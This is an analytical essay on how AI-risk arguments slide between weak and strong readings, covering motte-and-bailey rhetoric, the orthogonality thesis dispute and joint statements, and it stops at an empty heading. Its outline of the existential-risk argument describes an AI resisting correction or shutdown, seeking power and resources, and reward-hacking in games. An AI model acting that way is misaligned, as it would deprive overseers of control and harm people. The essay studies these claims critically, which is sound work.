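# Shifting between strong and weak readings in AI risk arguments

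## What it means to shift between a strong and a weak reading

Many sentences in the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have two readings, one weak and one strong. For example, a speaker might say "AI could be dangerous" in a public lecture about the end of humanity. When someone objects, the speaker replies that software already makes mistakes in hospitals and cars, that criminals already use it for fraud, and that any powerful technology can do harm. These points are all true, and the objector drops the objection. But much of the audience leaves thinking that AI will probably destroy humanity, although nobody has argued for that.

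The modest claim is the *weak reading* of the sentence. The *strong reading* asserts more, so more follows from it, but it is harder to defend. The conclusion usually depends on the strong reading. To *shift*, as happened in the lecture, is to defend a sentence on its weak reading while drawing conclusions from its strong one, or leaving the audience to draw them.

*Equivocation* is narrower. It is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that the argument only seems valid. For example, someone might argue that intelligent systems understand what people want, that a chess program is an intelligent system, and that a chess program therefore understands what people want. Both premises are plausible only if "intelligent" means something different in each, and in that case the conclusion does not follow. Many shifts rest on an equivocation like this one. Others are harder to catch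 because they are spread across a whole conversation or book, and no single argument contains both senses.

### The motte and bailey and two related devices

The usual name for this behaviour, "motte and bailey", comes from a critique of postmodernism. *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel 2005) describes five rhetorical manoeuvres that, in Shackel's view, sustained postmodernism long after its critics had refuted it. The paper is openly polemical, and its stated aim is to supply "a vocabulary of dismissal". Three of the five manoeuvres are relevant to arguments about AI.

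The simplest such shift is the *troll's truism*, a mildly ambiguous statement through which "an exciting falsehood may trade on a trivial truth". Shackel's stock example is the remark that anything constructed could be constructed differently. It is trivially true that people construct their beliefs and the meanings of their words, but the remark can also be taken to mean, falsely, that they construct the facts, which are therefore arbitrary. Listeners take away the exciting falsehood, and when a critic objects to it, the speaker defends only the trivial truth. A book title can be ambiguous in the same way. Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann called their book *The Social Construction of Reality*, then explained early on that they meant the construction of belief.

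A *motte and bailey* is the same thing on a larger scale. The motte of a medieval castle was a stone tower on a mound, dank but very hard to capture. The bailey was the pleasant land around it, protected only by a ditch. The inhabitants withdrew to the tower when seriously attacked and moved back out when the attackers gave up. In Shackel's analogy, the bailey is the bold position people want to hold, and the motte is the dull, safe one they retreat to when challenged.

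One way to build a motte is to redefine a word. Michel Foucault made striking claims about truth and power, but he also defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaces each use of the word with that definition, the passage becomes a set of mundane remarks about institutions. If Foucault was instead offering a real theory, on which a belief is true just when society has manufactured it in the right way, then the sun did go round the earth when society manufactured the belief that it did. The first reading is trivial and the second is absurd, and the passage seemed deep because Foucault never settled on either.

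The third device is the *equivocating fulcrum*, a word with a double meaning that an author has persuaded readers to accept and that can then be used in many arguments. "One equivocal fulcrum is good for a million fallacious equivocations", Shackel writes, because later authors pick the word up ready-made. The example is Jean-François Lyotard's demand that science "legitimate" itself, which could mean showing that science produces knowledge or showing that the knowledge is worth having. These questions have separate answers, but using one word for both makes them look like a single demand that nothing could meet, and Lyotard's successors have been announcing a crisis of knowledge ever since. Unlike a troll's truism, which does its damage in one sentence, a fulcrum can affect a whole literature, including authors who use the word in good faith.

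By 2014 bloggers were applying the term "motte and bailey" to all sorts of political and religious positions, and Shackel returned to the subject on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. Strictly, a motte and bailey is a doctrine, meaning a body of propositions, though some people had called it a fallacy and others strategic equivocation. A fallacy is an invalid argument, and equivocation requires a word to change its meaning, whereas someone can retreat from bold propositions to safe ones without any such change. But the doctrine makes fallacies easy to commit. The crudest is "Motte, therefore Bailey", in which a person gives good arguments for the safe claim as though they supported the bold one. The distinction between doctrine and fallacy matters when different people hold the two positions. None of them has committed a fallacy, but on Shackel's view a critic may still object to the doctrine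 they all profess, provided they do share one.

Scott Alexander's November 2014 blog post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, on Slate Star Codex, helped bring the idea to more readers. In one of its examples, some people predict a "singularity" with complete confidence because they say the word just means a time when technology is too different for anyone now to imagine. Everywhere else they use it to mean an intelligence explosion, a specific scenario that needs far more evidence. Alexander thinks such moves succeed because people argue over "vague clouds of ideas". He advises dropping the disputed word and stating the actual proposition, so that a change of subject is easy to see.

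The post also describes a mirror image, *weak-manning*, in which a critic attacks a real but unrepresentative opponent in order to make a position look worse. Two people who know both terms can accuse each other indefinitely. (Alexander calls the easily defended position "strong". In logic, and in the phrase "strong reading", the word goes the other way: a claim is stronger the more it asserts.)

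Shackel's claim that diagnosing a doctrine as a motte and bailey is "invariably fatal" to it is hard to accept. The concept is vague about whether the fault lies in a set of beliefs or in the way people argue for them. Almost any theory that is still growing, including a good one, has a secure core with more speculative claims around it. How defensible those claims are also depends on the defender, since one advocate may have nothing to offer except the retreat while another has a decent argument for the bold claim. It is reasonable to retreat and concede the bold claim, or to return to it later with new evidence. The fault lies in the conduct of people who go back and forth without doing either.

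Another problem with applying the concept to AI is that Shackel's descriptions tend to assume the bold claim is false. That may be fair where a critic has already refuted the claim, but in the AI debate, whether the strong reading is true is usually still an open question. The lecturer gave no support for the claim that AI will probably destroy us, but the claim could still be true. Identifying the shift shows at most that a particular argument fails to establish the claim, and only if the argument needs both readings, which has to be tested separately.

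### How bad, how likely, how many

Readings of a sentence about risk can differ in how bad the outcome is. "Dangerous" can describe anything from a wrong diagnosis to the death of everyone. More technical vocabulary helps less than one might hope. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both sides of the debate use it loosely. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who warns of the risks, seems to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, who criticizes the focus on such risks, switches between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks", although a long-term risk might be mild.

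Strong and weak readings can also differ in how likely the outcome is. Taken literally, "could" means only that something is possible, but people use such words to convey more than that. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) told participants how products vary and asked them to write natural sentences with "will" or "can". When laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours and that it *can* last 3.5. So speakers use "can" for the extreme end of the range, which is generally the rare case. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews experiments in which people chose the top value as a "possible" one even when only 5 to 10 per cent of the batteries lasted that long. Yet in another of the 2013 experiments, people took "can" to imply that the outcome was probable.

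So a speaker picks the word because the outcome is extreme, and therefore unlikely, but the hearer comes away thinking the outcome is both extreme and probable. The effect may be larger or smaller for AI extinction than for batteries, but it could lead an audience from the weak reading to the strong one even if the speaker is honest.

As Teigen notes, "high risk" can mean that the harm is very likely, very severe, or some combination. Even when the harm is fixed, the phrase can suggest very different probabilities. One health authority recommended calling any medical risk above 1 per cent "high", but students and doctors took the same phrase to mean something like 40 to 50 per cent.

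Readings can also differ in how many cases a claim covers. "AI systems deceive their users" has no "some" or "most" in it, and linguists call such sentences *generics*. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees. Each finding appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk…"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might", and participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale. Across all groups, including two AI chatbots, the past-tense and hedged versions scored about a third of a point lower than the generics. Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower, while experts from other fields did not differ reliably from laypeople.

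These gaps are modest, and none of the findings concerned AI. But if the pattern carries over, when a researcher writes that AI systems deceive their users and means three models on one test, readers will take the claim to cover far more systems.

This may be worse in the AI risk debate because its claims are about harm. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* describes a hypothesis that people accept generics more readily when the feature is consequential, and above all when it is harmful. "Sharks bite swimmers" sounds fine, though very few sharks ever do. Such a tendency would make evolutionary sense, since failing to avoid a dangerous animal is worse than avoiding a harmless one. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) tested the idea in three preregistered experiments in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*. They found that danger made people more willing to endorse a generic,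 but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the effect.

Severity, likelihood and scope can vary separately, so a sentence may have several strong readings. "An AI could kill everyone" is as strong as possible on severity but indicates very little about likelihood. A strong claim is not a problem in itself. In a *Time* op-ed quoted in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, argued that the most likely result of building superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Because he states the outcome, the rough likelihood and the conditions, the claim has no weak reading to retreat to, even if one thinks it is badly wrong.

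### The argument for existential risk in outline

Many of the disputed sentences belong to one line of reasoning, which Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected that it relies on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". Häggström (2021) calls the reasoning standard by now and defends it against their objection in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

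The argument concludes that AI poses an *existential risk*, which broadly means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, though some authors mean only extinction. In the outline that Swoboda and colleagues give, it begins with the difficulty of specifying what we want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that he could no longer eat, and an AI might likewise pursue a goal that its makers stated but did not intend. More intelligence would not necessarily fix this, because according to the *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places this thesis at the centre of Bostrom's case. The next step is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with many different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival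 and resources. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) repeats the standard example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which endangers humanity by gathering resources and protecting itself in order to make more of them. The argument then turns to *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, along with the changes this brings to the world. In many versions, *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly improves AI, drives takeoff and makes it fast. In the final step, people notice that the system is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it or switch it off, but it has reason to resist and is now capable enough to succeed.

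Versions of the argument lean on different steps. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, locates the threat in the combination of a rapid takeoff with unpredictable goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out in order to dispute it, has no premise about speed at all. It makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

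1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems with the goals we intend ("aligned" systems) will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
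6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith is more careful than most about scope and severity. His fourth claim covers only "some" systems, and his fifth specifies a total loss of power. But the phrase "high-impact ways" in the fourth claim could describe an AI that seizes a company's servers or one that seizes a country. Evidence of an AI seizing servers would support the fourth claim, but the fifth would need much more.

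## Testing whether an argument depends on two readings

An ambiguous word does not always harm an argument. If the argument works with one meaning of the word throughout, its author can adopt that meaning and carry on. The trouble comes when the argument needs two meanings at once. A substitution test can show whether it does:

1. Write out the premises and the conclusion as full sentences, including any premise the speaker left unstated.
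2. Find the key words and list the readings of each.
3. Choose one reading of a key word and substitute it wherever the word appears.
4. Ask whether the conclusion still follows and whether every premise is still plausible.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the other readings.

An argument depends on the ambiguity if it fails under each reading when that reading is used throughout. If it holds under one reading, its conclusion must use that reading too, and may be weaker than its author intended.

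The earlier argument was that a chess program understands what people want because it is an intelligent system, but this fails on both readings of "intelligent". If the word means "very good at a difficult task", the chess program qualifies, but we have no reason to think that every intelligent system understands people. If it means "as broadly capable as a person", intelligent systems probably do understand people, but the chess program is not one of them.

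In this example the conclusion follows on either reading, but each reading makes a premise implausible. This is typical, because using one meaning throughout usually makes an argument valid. The result therefore depends on a judgement about which premises are plausible. It also depends on whether the list in step 2 is complete, since the argument may work on a reading that the critic never thought of. Drawing the premises as a diagram helps with longer arguments.

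### The charge against the word "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, run what amounts to this test on the standard argument for existential risk. They reduce the argument to three lines:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

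The argument leaves unstated the premise that connects uncontrolled AI with disaster. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, Müller and Cannon supplied it. They wrote that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, then there is an existential risk. A commenter also objected to the word "would" in the premise about control, since most people who worry about AI think only that it *could* escape control. Müller and Cannon answered that they had meant "definitely", but that the argument may not require it. It does not, because the conclusion is only that there is a risk.

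Müller and Cannon's main concern is the word "intelligence". In the premise about control, they take it to mean *general intelligence*, the kind humans have. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", which suggests a mind like ours but more capable in every way. In the orthogonality premise, they take "intelligence" to mean *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding means to a given end. Bostrom (2012) introduced the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he used "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on its own reading, but the conclusion does not follow if the readings differ. So they test the argument with each reading used in both premises.

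Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout. The premise about control is fine, but the orthogonality premise becomes doubtful, because general intelligence seems to include the ability to think about one's goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as pointless and stop. Defenders of the premise would have to show that a superintelligent AI could not or would not reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or would not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon point out that humans sometimes do all three.

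If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence instead, the orthogonality premise holds, since the same skill at chess could serve the goal of winning or the goal of losing. But the premise about control becomes doubtful. The Go program AlphaGo plays far better than any human, yet it threatens nobody because it cannot reason about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and work out, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off.

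Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps reassessing what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a dangerous AI would need the general's ability, and ask why an AI with that ability wouldn't also question its own goals. They imagine an "AlphaGo+++" that can come to think that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. This limit on its thinking seems arbitrary to them.

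The argument has now failed twice, and Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might repair it. The first is relativism. If no goal is better than any other, there is nothing to discover by reflection, and even a general intelligence could have any goal. But then human extinction is a "risk" only by the standards of people who dislike it, and the people who warn about AI have not said they mean this. The second assumption is that an AI might see that its goal is wrong and not be moved to change it. Müller and Cannon reply that this needs its own defence, and that with it the argument would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. They conclude that there is as yet no sound argument of this kind, but allow that they may be mistaken and that purely instrumental AI could still do very serious damage.

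### Häggström's reply

According to Häggström, instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI that wants to maximize paperclips only needs to be extremely good at achieving its goal, which is what instrumental intelligence means. He struggles to think of any part of intelligence that could not serve some goal.

The reply depends on the difference between a *final* goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental* goal, which it pursues as a means. A superintelligent AI would think about its instrumental goals all the time. It could also think about its final goal, and perhaps sometimes would, but it would rarely have reason to change it. Suppose the paperclip maximizer wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching to ecosystems would produce fewer, so it keeps its current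 goal.

In exceptional cases, changing its goal would be the best way for a paperclip maximizer to get paperclips. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximizer changed its goal, and offer it a huge number of paperclips if it did. The maximizer would then change its goal because of the bargain, without any moral insight.

Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the complaint about AlphaGo+++. Calling a thought "accessible" to an AI could mean that the AI can consider it, or that the AI can come to accept it as true. A superintelligent AI could certainly consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means "fewer wins at Go", the claim that killing all humans has negative utility is false, and greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept a false claim.

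In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, a later defence of the thesis, Dung argues that a superintelligent AI might be better than anyone at writing ethics papers and still not care about doing what is right.

Häggström's reply succeeds against the narrow charge of equivocation. Müller and Cannon quote one definition of instrumental intelligence, from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". AlphaGo does badly by this definition because it can act in only one environment. So intelligence can be read as both broad and instrumental, and both premises are at least plausible on that reading.

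Müller and Cannon reject this combination because they think a mind with broad intelligence would also reflect on its goals. But "reflecting on goals" is ambiguous too, since it can mean revising an instrumental goal or questioning a final one. The general in their example gives up a battle to win the war but never asks whether the war is worth winning. She revises an instrumental goal while her final goal stays fixed, so she is a good example of the kind of mind they say cannot exist.

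This does not show that such a mind would keep its final goal forever. One commenter on LessWrong offered AIXI-tl as proof that it could. AIXI-tl is a mathematically defined agent that pursues a fixed goal with superhuman skill, but it needs far more computing power than any real computer has. Another commenter replied that AIXI cannot reason about its goals at all, so its stability is no evidence about agents that can.

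Häggström admits that the reply would mostly fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that such truths exist. Some 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, which ties moral judgement to motivation, though many internalists hold a milder version than the argument needs. Dung doubts that we would be safe even if the strict version were true, because it would imply only that an AI that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone was not making a sincere moral judgement.

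Häggström's own case also has a weak point. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximizer could not realize that some other goal was better and adopt it. Häggström answered that its final goal would then never have been simply to maximize paperclips. This answer assumes that a superintelligent AI can have a stable final goal of that kind, which is the point in dispute, and Häggström concedes that the answer is somewhat circular. If every change of goal is taken to prove that the real goal was something else, no counterexample can refute the orthogonality thesis, but the thesis is also less useful for predicting how an AI will behave.

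### Possible minds and likely minds

Even when "intelligence" has a single meaning, the word "can" in "any level of intelligence can go with any goals" has two readings. The weak reading is that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is possible, while the strong reading is that such minds are likely, so that if people build a superintelligent AI, it will probably have goals that conflict with ours. Bostrom's original wording, "could in principle", fits the weak reading, and a footnote explains that it concerns logical possibility. The thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent AI some chosen goal would be easy in practice. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, also uses the weak reading, treating the thesis as a claim that at least one such agent exists among all possible designs.

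The phrase "strong orthogonality" is itself ambiguous. Yudkowsky uses it for the claim that an agent with a strange goal need not be any more complicated or defective than the goal itself requires. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use it for the claim that intelligence and goals can combine freely in *any* environment, whereas their weak version requires only that *some* environment allows each combination. They argue against the strong version because an AI among equally powerful rivals might rewrite its goals so that the others could trust its promises, and under fierce competition all the survivors might end up wanting nearly the same things. An AI with no rivals would have no such reason to change. Neither definition covers how likely a dangerous AI is, so refuting "strong orthogonality" in one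 of these senses may not address the worry about likelihood.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the orthogonality thesis as a motte and bailey. The weakest claim, the motte, is that unfriendly AI is possible. A stronger claim is that there is a substantial chance of it, and the strongest is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so unfriendly AI is nearly certain. The post reports a poll in which 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose an answer about possibility instead. The samples are tiny, and a comment under the reworded poll may have influenced the answers, but the results suggest that people who use the term disagree about what it means.

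People often move from the weak reading to the strong one by arguing that the space of possible minds is so large, and the fraction that is safe for humans so small, that we shouldn't expect to build a safe one. This assumes that building an AI is like drawing a mind at random, but nearly all developers are trying to build one that is compatible with humans. Whether they will succeed is an engineering question that can't be settled by the size of the space. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor similarly locates the main ambiguity in the words "could in principle", because every combination of intelligence and goal might exist mathematically while some are far more natural and likely than others.

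Dung offers evidence for something closer to the strong reading. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, developers choose a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as it can. This works for almost any reward, including badly chosen ones. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to go round in circles for points instead of playing properly. This suggests that skill can be combined with very different goals in practice as well as in theory. But Dung notes that it is an open question whether almost any reward could also produce the full range of abilities a superintelligent AI would need.

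Refuting the strong reading would not make AI safe. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist but denies that training and competition would produce one. It predicts that AI systems that value intelligence for its own sake will outcompete those with petty goals. But it offers no assurance that the winners would care about humans, so an AI whose goal is sensible by its own standards could still be disastrous for us.

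Sometimes the weak reading is enough for an argument. If someone claims that a sufficiently intelligent AI would *have* to be good, a single possible counterexample refutes the claim, however unlikely it is. Yudkowsky uses the orthogonality thesis this way against what he calls "inevitablist" views. The weak reading therefore shows that developers cannot rely on intelligence alone to make an AI safe, but anyone who concludes from it that AI will probably kill us has shifted to a stronger reading. Thorstad finds a similar gap in instrumental convergence, between what would be useful to an AI and what the AI will pursue.

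### How likely a catastrophe must be to justify a precaution

The conclusion that AI "poses an existential risk" also has a weak and a strong reading. Häggström treats any probability above zero as a risk, so the conclusion holds even if there is a good chance that objective morality would restrain the AI. But Häggström adds in a footnote that "nonzero" should not suggest "very small", and gives a personal estimate of around 10 per cent over the next hundred years. The argument supports only a nonzero probability. Whether that is enough depends on what someone wants to do about the risk.

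Suppose that a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cost an amount *L*. A precaution costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the probability. On average it prevents a loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth taking when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

The comparison of three precautions below uses invented numbers throughout and values the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion. For the long halt, for example, the threshold is $50 trillion divided by half of $1,000 trillion, which is 10 per cent.

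| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Catastrophe must be likelier than | Dangerous goals must be likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety audits | $100 million | 10% | 1 in a million | 4 in a million |
| Slowdown | $5 trillion | 25% | 2% | 8% |
| Long halt | $50 trillion | 50% | 10% | 40% |

The last column connects the calculation to orthogonality, which is relevant only to whether the AI would have dangerous goals. The column assumes a 50 per cent chance that someone builds a superintelligent AI, and a 50 per cent chance that such an AI would cause a catastrophe if its goals were dangerous. The probability of catastrophe is then a quarter of the probability that the goals are dangerous.

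To justify the halt, someone would have to show that a superintelligent AI is fairly likely to have dangerous goals, which requires the strong reading. Justifying the audits requires far less. The weak reading alone does not establish even the 4 in a million, since something logically possible can have a probability of one in a trillion. But it removes one common reason for putting the figure near zero, the belief that a superintelligent AI would have to be good. Someone who gives up that belief would need very strong evidence of another kind to be sure that the figure is below 4 in a million.

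People can therefore agree about the probability and still disagree about whether "the risk" justifies action, because they have different actions in mind. If the probability of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the audits cost $100 million and prevent an expected loss of $1 trillion, while the halt costs $50 trillion and prevents an expected loss of $5 trillion.

These thresholds depend heavily on the value of *L*. If counting future generations makes the loss a thousand times larger, the threshold for the halt falls from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent. If the loss is large enough, almost any possibility of it will justify almost any sacrifice. This is the reasoning of Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward is supposed to decide what we do, and Häggström explicitly rejects it as a basis for worrying about AI. Someone who argues for a halt this way doesn't need a strong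 claim about likelihood, but must defend a strong claim about value.

Costs are uncertain too. A long halt might delay medical advances that would have saved many lives, which would raise the threshold for justifying it. Passing the test also shows only that a precaution is better than doing nothing. The $100 million for audits might do more good if spent on vaccines. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly argues that any uncertainty about whether AI will be friendly justifies some concern, but that other problems deserve more priority the more confident we are that it will be.

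## Telling a shift apart from a change of mind or a disagreement within a group

The substitution test can show that an argument needs two readings of a word, but it can't show that anyone has actually argued that way. Sometimes a critic has assembled the argument, taking the modest claim from a careful paper and the dramatic one from somebody else's interview. To accuse a particular person of a shift, a critic needs evidence of four things:

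1. The same person or organization asserted both readings.
2. They held both in the same period, and had not replaced one with the other.
3. They drew a conclusion that needs the strong reading, or led their audience to draw it.
4. When challenged, they defended only the weak reading, and then neither withdrew the strong one nor gave separate reasons for it.

The lecturer who defended "AI could be dangerous" by talking about errors in hospital software meets all four conditions. It would not have been a shift if a colleague had given that answer, or if the lecturer had added "so I have shown only that AI can do some harm". None of the conditions requires bad faith, because people can shift without noticing.

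### Arguments that changed over the years

In the late 2010s, several people who took AI risk seriously noticed that the usual reasons for worrying about it had changed. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, starts with Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. On Adamczewski's account, Bostrom locates the danger in AI with goals we did not intend, assumes that AI will improve in a sudden jump (a "discontinuity"), and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. The conclusion depends heavily on the jump, because a system that leapt ahead of all others could overpower everyone, and its makers could not learn by trial and error. It might also behave well while weak and turn on them once they could no longer stop it.

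Later arguments dropped parts of this. The researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that even without a sudden jump, misaligned AIs spread throughout the economy could cause human values to lose importance. Adamczewski thought they seemed undecided about whether this would count as an existential risk. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away what we value. Adamczewski thought these harms would rarely be existential in scale, and that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the older ones.

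In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) uses the term "justification drift" for cases where a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. Its members may be looking for reasons to believe what they already believe. Garfinkel compares the drift to a "check engine light". It is a reason to look more closely, but it does not show what, if anything, is wrong.

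Richard Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, counted six distinct arguments after hearing how varied people's reasons were at a conference. Ngo shared Garfinkel's worry but also offered Beth Barnes's comparison with nuclear weapons. Before anyone had built them, one person might have feared their deliberate use, and others an accident, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political instability. A 1930s anti-nuclear movement might have been just as divided over its reasons, but its overall concern would still have been sound.

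An early advocate of AI safety commented on Ngo's post that the suspicion was unfair to the field's founders. Many of the "new" arguments had appeared in early discussions, but nobody had written them up as clearly. Ngo replied that a field's arguments can change because newcomers reject the old ones and bring their own, the original advocates change their minds, or people emphasize different parts of what they always believed. None of these is a shift in the sense used here, because none requires anyone to defend one claim while relying on another.

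Ngo still thought that newcomers' disagreements and changes of mind were weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. The advocate replied that even an important field would see some of both, so only an unusual amount should count. Suppose someone is initially 50 per cent confident that the danger is real. They think a field's arguments would change this much with probability 60 per cent if its danger were real and 80 per cent if it were not (I invented these numbers). Learning of the change should lower their confidence to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40), or about 43 per cent. If the two probabilities were equal, their confidence should not change. Nobody has measured how often the arguments of sound and unsound fields change, so I would not put much weight on this evidence in either direction.

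Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, cites all three authors and agrees that some arguments have drifted. But for Carlsmith and various acquaintances, the basic argument has been "pretty constant". That argument, which never depended on a sudden takeoff, is that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and might have incentives to disempower humans if their objectives were problematic.

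This is compatible with Adamczewski's history, which is about prominent arguments rather than what each person privately found convincing. But the constant core says only that AIs *might* have such incentives, whereas *Superintelligence* used the discontinuity to conclude that catastrophe was *likely*. Anyone who gives up the discontinuity needs either new reasons for "likely" or a lower estimate. Carlsmith gives a lower estimate, which he reaches by assigning a probability to each of the six premises. Someone who kept saying "likely" but defended only the core would be shifting.

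Dates let readers see what an author believed and when, which makes an honest change of mind easy to recognize. Carlsmith's report put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent when it came out in April 2021, and a note dated May 2022 raised this to more than 10 per cent. Ngo later added a note to the six arguments, saying that three of them and the strong version of a fourth now seemed to be facets of one core argument. An author who revises without saying so may be just as honest, but readers will find it harder to tell.

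### Joint statements

A joint statement has to be acceptable to everyone who signs it, so it often says less than many of them believe. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, is one sentence long. It calls for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. It doesn't say how likely extinction is, how it would happen or what anyone should do about it. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Bill Gates and a member of the US Congress.

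Someone who thought the probability of extinction was 1 per cent could sign this statement as readily as someone who thought it was 90 per cent. The statement is therefore good evidence that many experts take the risk seriously, but a campaigner who cites it to show that experts *expect* extinction attributes to the signatories a stronger claim than they signed. Nor is a more alarming view in an interview enough to show that a signatory has shifted.

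The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports it. By July 2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures. Its preamble lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction, and signatories don't have to share all of them.

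In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026), the signatories give different reasons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls superintelligent machines immoral, unnecessary and dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that grooms children and makes money from advertising, and says this is what technology companies mean by "superintelligence". The preamble uses the word for AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so signatories may not agree on what they want to prohibit.

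They also describe the demand differently. Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that "experts want to ban it". The two descriptions come from different people, and a prohibition that ends when certain conditions are met can reasonably be described either way, so they aren't good evidence of a motte and bailey, with a ban for the headlines and a safety requirement for the critics. A critic has a better complaint against the institute, which published both descriptions in one document without explaining how they fit together.

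Tegmark's other claim in the press release, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", is harder to defend. In the institute's poll, 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development, and 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The 95 per cent appears to be everyone outside the 5 per cent, which would include people who were unsure. The poll supports the weak claim that few Americans like the status quo, but Tegmark made a stronger one. He would be shifting between the two if he defended his sentence by pointing to the 5 per cent and then went on using it.

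Some critics objected that the demand was vague. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (Mowshowitz, 2025) describes an exchange in which Dean Ball argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Scott Alexander replied that people can establish a shared aim first and then work out a plan. Tegmark added that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". I think this is a fair defence as long as the signatures count only as support for the shared aim. A campaigner who cited all 71,000 signatures in favour of a particular international agency would be claiming support that the signatories never gave.

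### Strong claims held openly

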